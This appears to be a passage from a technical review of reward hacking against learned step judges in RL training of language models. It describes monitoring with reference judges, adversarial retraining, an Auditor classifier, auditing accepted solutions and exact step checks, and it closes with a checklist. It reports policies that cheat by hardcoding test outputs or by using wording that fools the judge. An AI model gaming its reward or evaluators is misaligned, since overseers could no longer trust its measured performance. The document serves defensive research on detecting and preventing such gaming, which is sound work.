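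For a mathematical step judge, the equivalent test would pair a correct solution with a copy that contains one planted error, and measure how often the judge rates the flawed copy higher. Grouping the pairs by type of error would show which mistakes the judge tends to miss. The test would cover only the errors its designers thought to plant.

### Watching the run

The judge's own scores can't show whether a run is going wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this for judges that accept every correct answer. If the judge accepts a total of 34 for the shirt problem, the training log is the same whether 34 is right or wrong. Logging more of the same scores doesn't help, so monitoring a run requires information about correctness from another source.

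At regular intervals, the team scores a sample of the policy's outputs with both the training judge and a reference judge, then plots the two averages. Lyu and colleagues, for example, checked 200 outputs every 10 training steps. Where the final answers are known, a program that checks them can serve as the reference. *VeriGate* also tracks the share of responses that get a high step reward despite a wrong final answer, which shows whether the judge is rewarding bad responses even when average accuracy is steady.

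Overall agreement between the judges can be high even when most of the additional solutions accepted after training are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 40 of 100 solutions before training, all of them correct, and later accepts 70, of which 50 are correct. If it never rejects a correct solution, it still judges 80 of the 100 correctly, but 20 of the 30 additional solutions it accepts are wrong.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a measure of this kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judges check responses against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger models reviews the criteria that the training judge newly credits. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

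Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test checks for a different fault, that the policy has learned wording that raises the judge's scores. The rephrasing model can fix or introduce errors, so someone should check a few of its outputs. The test also doesn't catch a false step that keeps its score after rewording.

When the reference judge has the same flaw as the training judge, as in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, both judges' average scores rise together and the plot doesn't reveal the problem. Adding more language models to the panel helps less than it seems, because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. A final-answer check, a proof checker or a human expert is more likely to catch what the training judge misses.

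The reference can also use the same bad standard as the judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel largely agreed with the stronger judge about which criteria the responses met. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that judges given no criteria preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

Somebody has to read samples, especially the highest-scoring ones. Automated readers can help with the volume. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in one study. However, they also describe a detector for coding agents that remained poor at spotting hacks that depend on a program's meaning.

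### Retraining the judge on attacks

A judge can be trained to correct the flaws that testing finds, though it may still have others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, fine-tuning judges on strings known to fool them cut the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented the eight collapses that occurred without it. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

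Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compare retraining with an alternative that leaves the judge unchanged. They first train a "Hacker" policy to find responses that the judge overrates, alongside an "Auditor", a small classifier that uses the judge's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. They then train the real policy, using the judge's score times $A^\gamma$ as the reward. With $\gamma = 3$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 73% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps less than 1%.

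The table shows results for an 8B Llama model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by hardcoding the expected test outputs.

| Training | Solutions that cheat | Solutions that pass hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original judge | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Judge retrained on the Hacker's responses | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original judge with the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

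Retraining removed a little under half of the cheating, and the Auditor removed about two thirds. The Auditor needs access to the judge's activations and an extra round of adversarial training. It also needs examples from the right kind of task, since Auditors trained on flattery or padding were poor at detecting cheating in code. The judges in this study gave each response a single overall score.

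Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply adversarial training to single steps. A generator alters a correct step and earns a reward of 1 if the result is wrong but the judge accepts it, 0 if the judge catches the error, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The judge trains on these altered steps as the generator improves.

A 12B Gemma policy trained with this judge, which returns a label without writing reasons, scored 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with a step judge trained on search data and 80.0% with final-answer rewards. These scores show that the judge was more useful, but they don't measure how often the policy fooled it. The judge still missed theorems applied without checking their conditions, such as the alternating series test used on a series that doesn't alternate.

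*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest trial on a judge that writes. The judge reads a solution in slices of up to about 320 tokens. For each slice, it writes a brief analysis, a verdict and a short rationale, all within 128 tokens. It trains alongside the policy and earns rewards for distinguishing the policy's slices from reference slices and for giving verdicts that match whether the final answer is correct.

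Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 54.0% to 61.3% for a 7B policy and from 43.7% to 53.7% for an 8B one. These gains are measured against the starting models, and the policy was also rewarded for correct answers, so they are weak evidence of resistance to gaming. The team warns that training the judge and policy together can invite reward hacking, with the judge becoming lenient and the policy writing plausible but shallow steps.

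### Auditing some of the accepted solutions

Moya and colleagues correct the policy's updates rather than the judge. An audit determines whether accepted responses are correct. Their method uses the audited errors to compute a change to the policy that would make such errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect how fast overall acceptance rises. Because overall acceptance still rises at the same rate, any reduction in wrong accepted responses is matched by an equal increase in correct ones.

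The researchers tested the correction on a task in which a small model replaces digits according to rules and the checker looks only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

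This result is striking, but it comes from a toy problem with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, errors of a single known kind, and audits that were always right. Auditing solutions to real problems would be expensive. If Rahman and colleagues' judge accepted half of its 272,000 solutions, experts would have to read 34,000 of them to audit a quarter of those accepted.

A simpler option is to use a trusted checker as the reward from time to time, but it may be needed often. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, using the checker every 10 steps made learning slow down instead of stall, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps. Neither approach appears to have been tested in published work with a step judge that writes reasons.

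### Computing step rewards with exact checks

A program can check some steps in place of a learned judge. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a policy to state its intermediate claims in a fixed format. During reinforcement learning, a program then extracts and checks each claim and adds the result to the reward for the final answer.

On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, a 0.6B policy reached about the same accuracy with the step checks (76.3%) as without them (76.0%). But 90.5% of its arithmetic claims were true with the checks, compared with 65.8% without them, and its final answer matched its own reasoning 88.9% of the time, compared with 62.1%. In chess, where an engine can check the claims, an 8B Llama model trained only on its chosen moves picked the move that its own analysis rated best 31% of the time, compared with 98.5% with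 the checks.

The method takes little compute, but it needs a rigid format and claims that a program can test. It also catches only the errors that the program tests for, so an arithmetic check would pass step 3 of the shirt solution, which correctly multiplies the wrong price. Arunkumar and colleagues' padded explanations show the same weakness, since their scorer was also an exact program that checked the wrong property. It would be sensible to leave the arithmetic to a program and ask the judge whether each calculation was the right one to make.

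### A checklist

For a generative step judge, a "no" to any of the first four questions is a good reason to delay training.

1. Has the team measured exposure for its list of degenerate solutions, using the actual starting policy and problems? In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy exploited no flaw with an exposure below 1.92, though that threshold may not carry over to other policies.
2. Does the judge usually score a correct solution above a copy with one planted error, and does it err towards low scores?
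3. Is there a reference that works differently from the judge, such as a final-answer check, a program or an expert?
4. Has the team decided in advance what share of wrong solutions among new acceptances will stop the run?
5. Where a program can check the outcome, does the policy earn reasoning rewards only when the outcome is right?
6. Does the reward survive rephrasing, both early and late in training?
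7. Does someone regularly read the highest-scoring solutions along with the judge's rationales, perhaps helped by a second judge that checks whether the reported faults exist?
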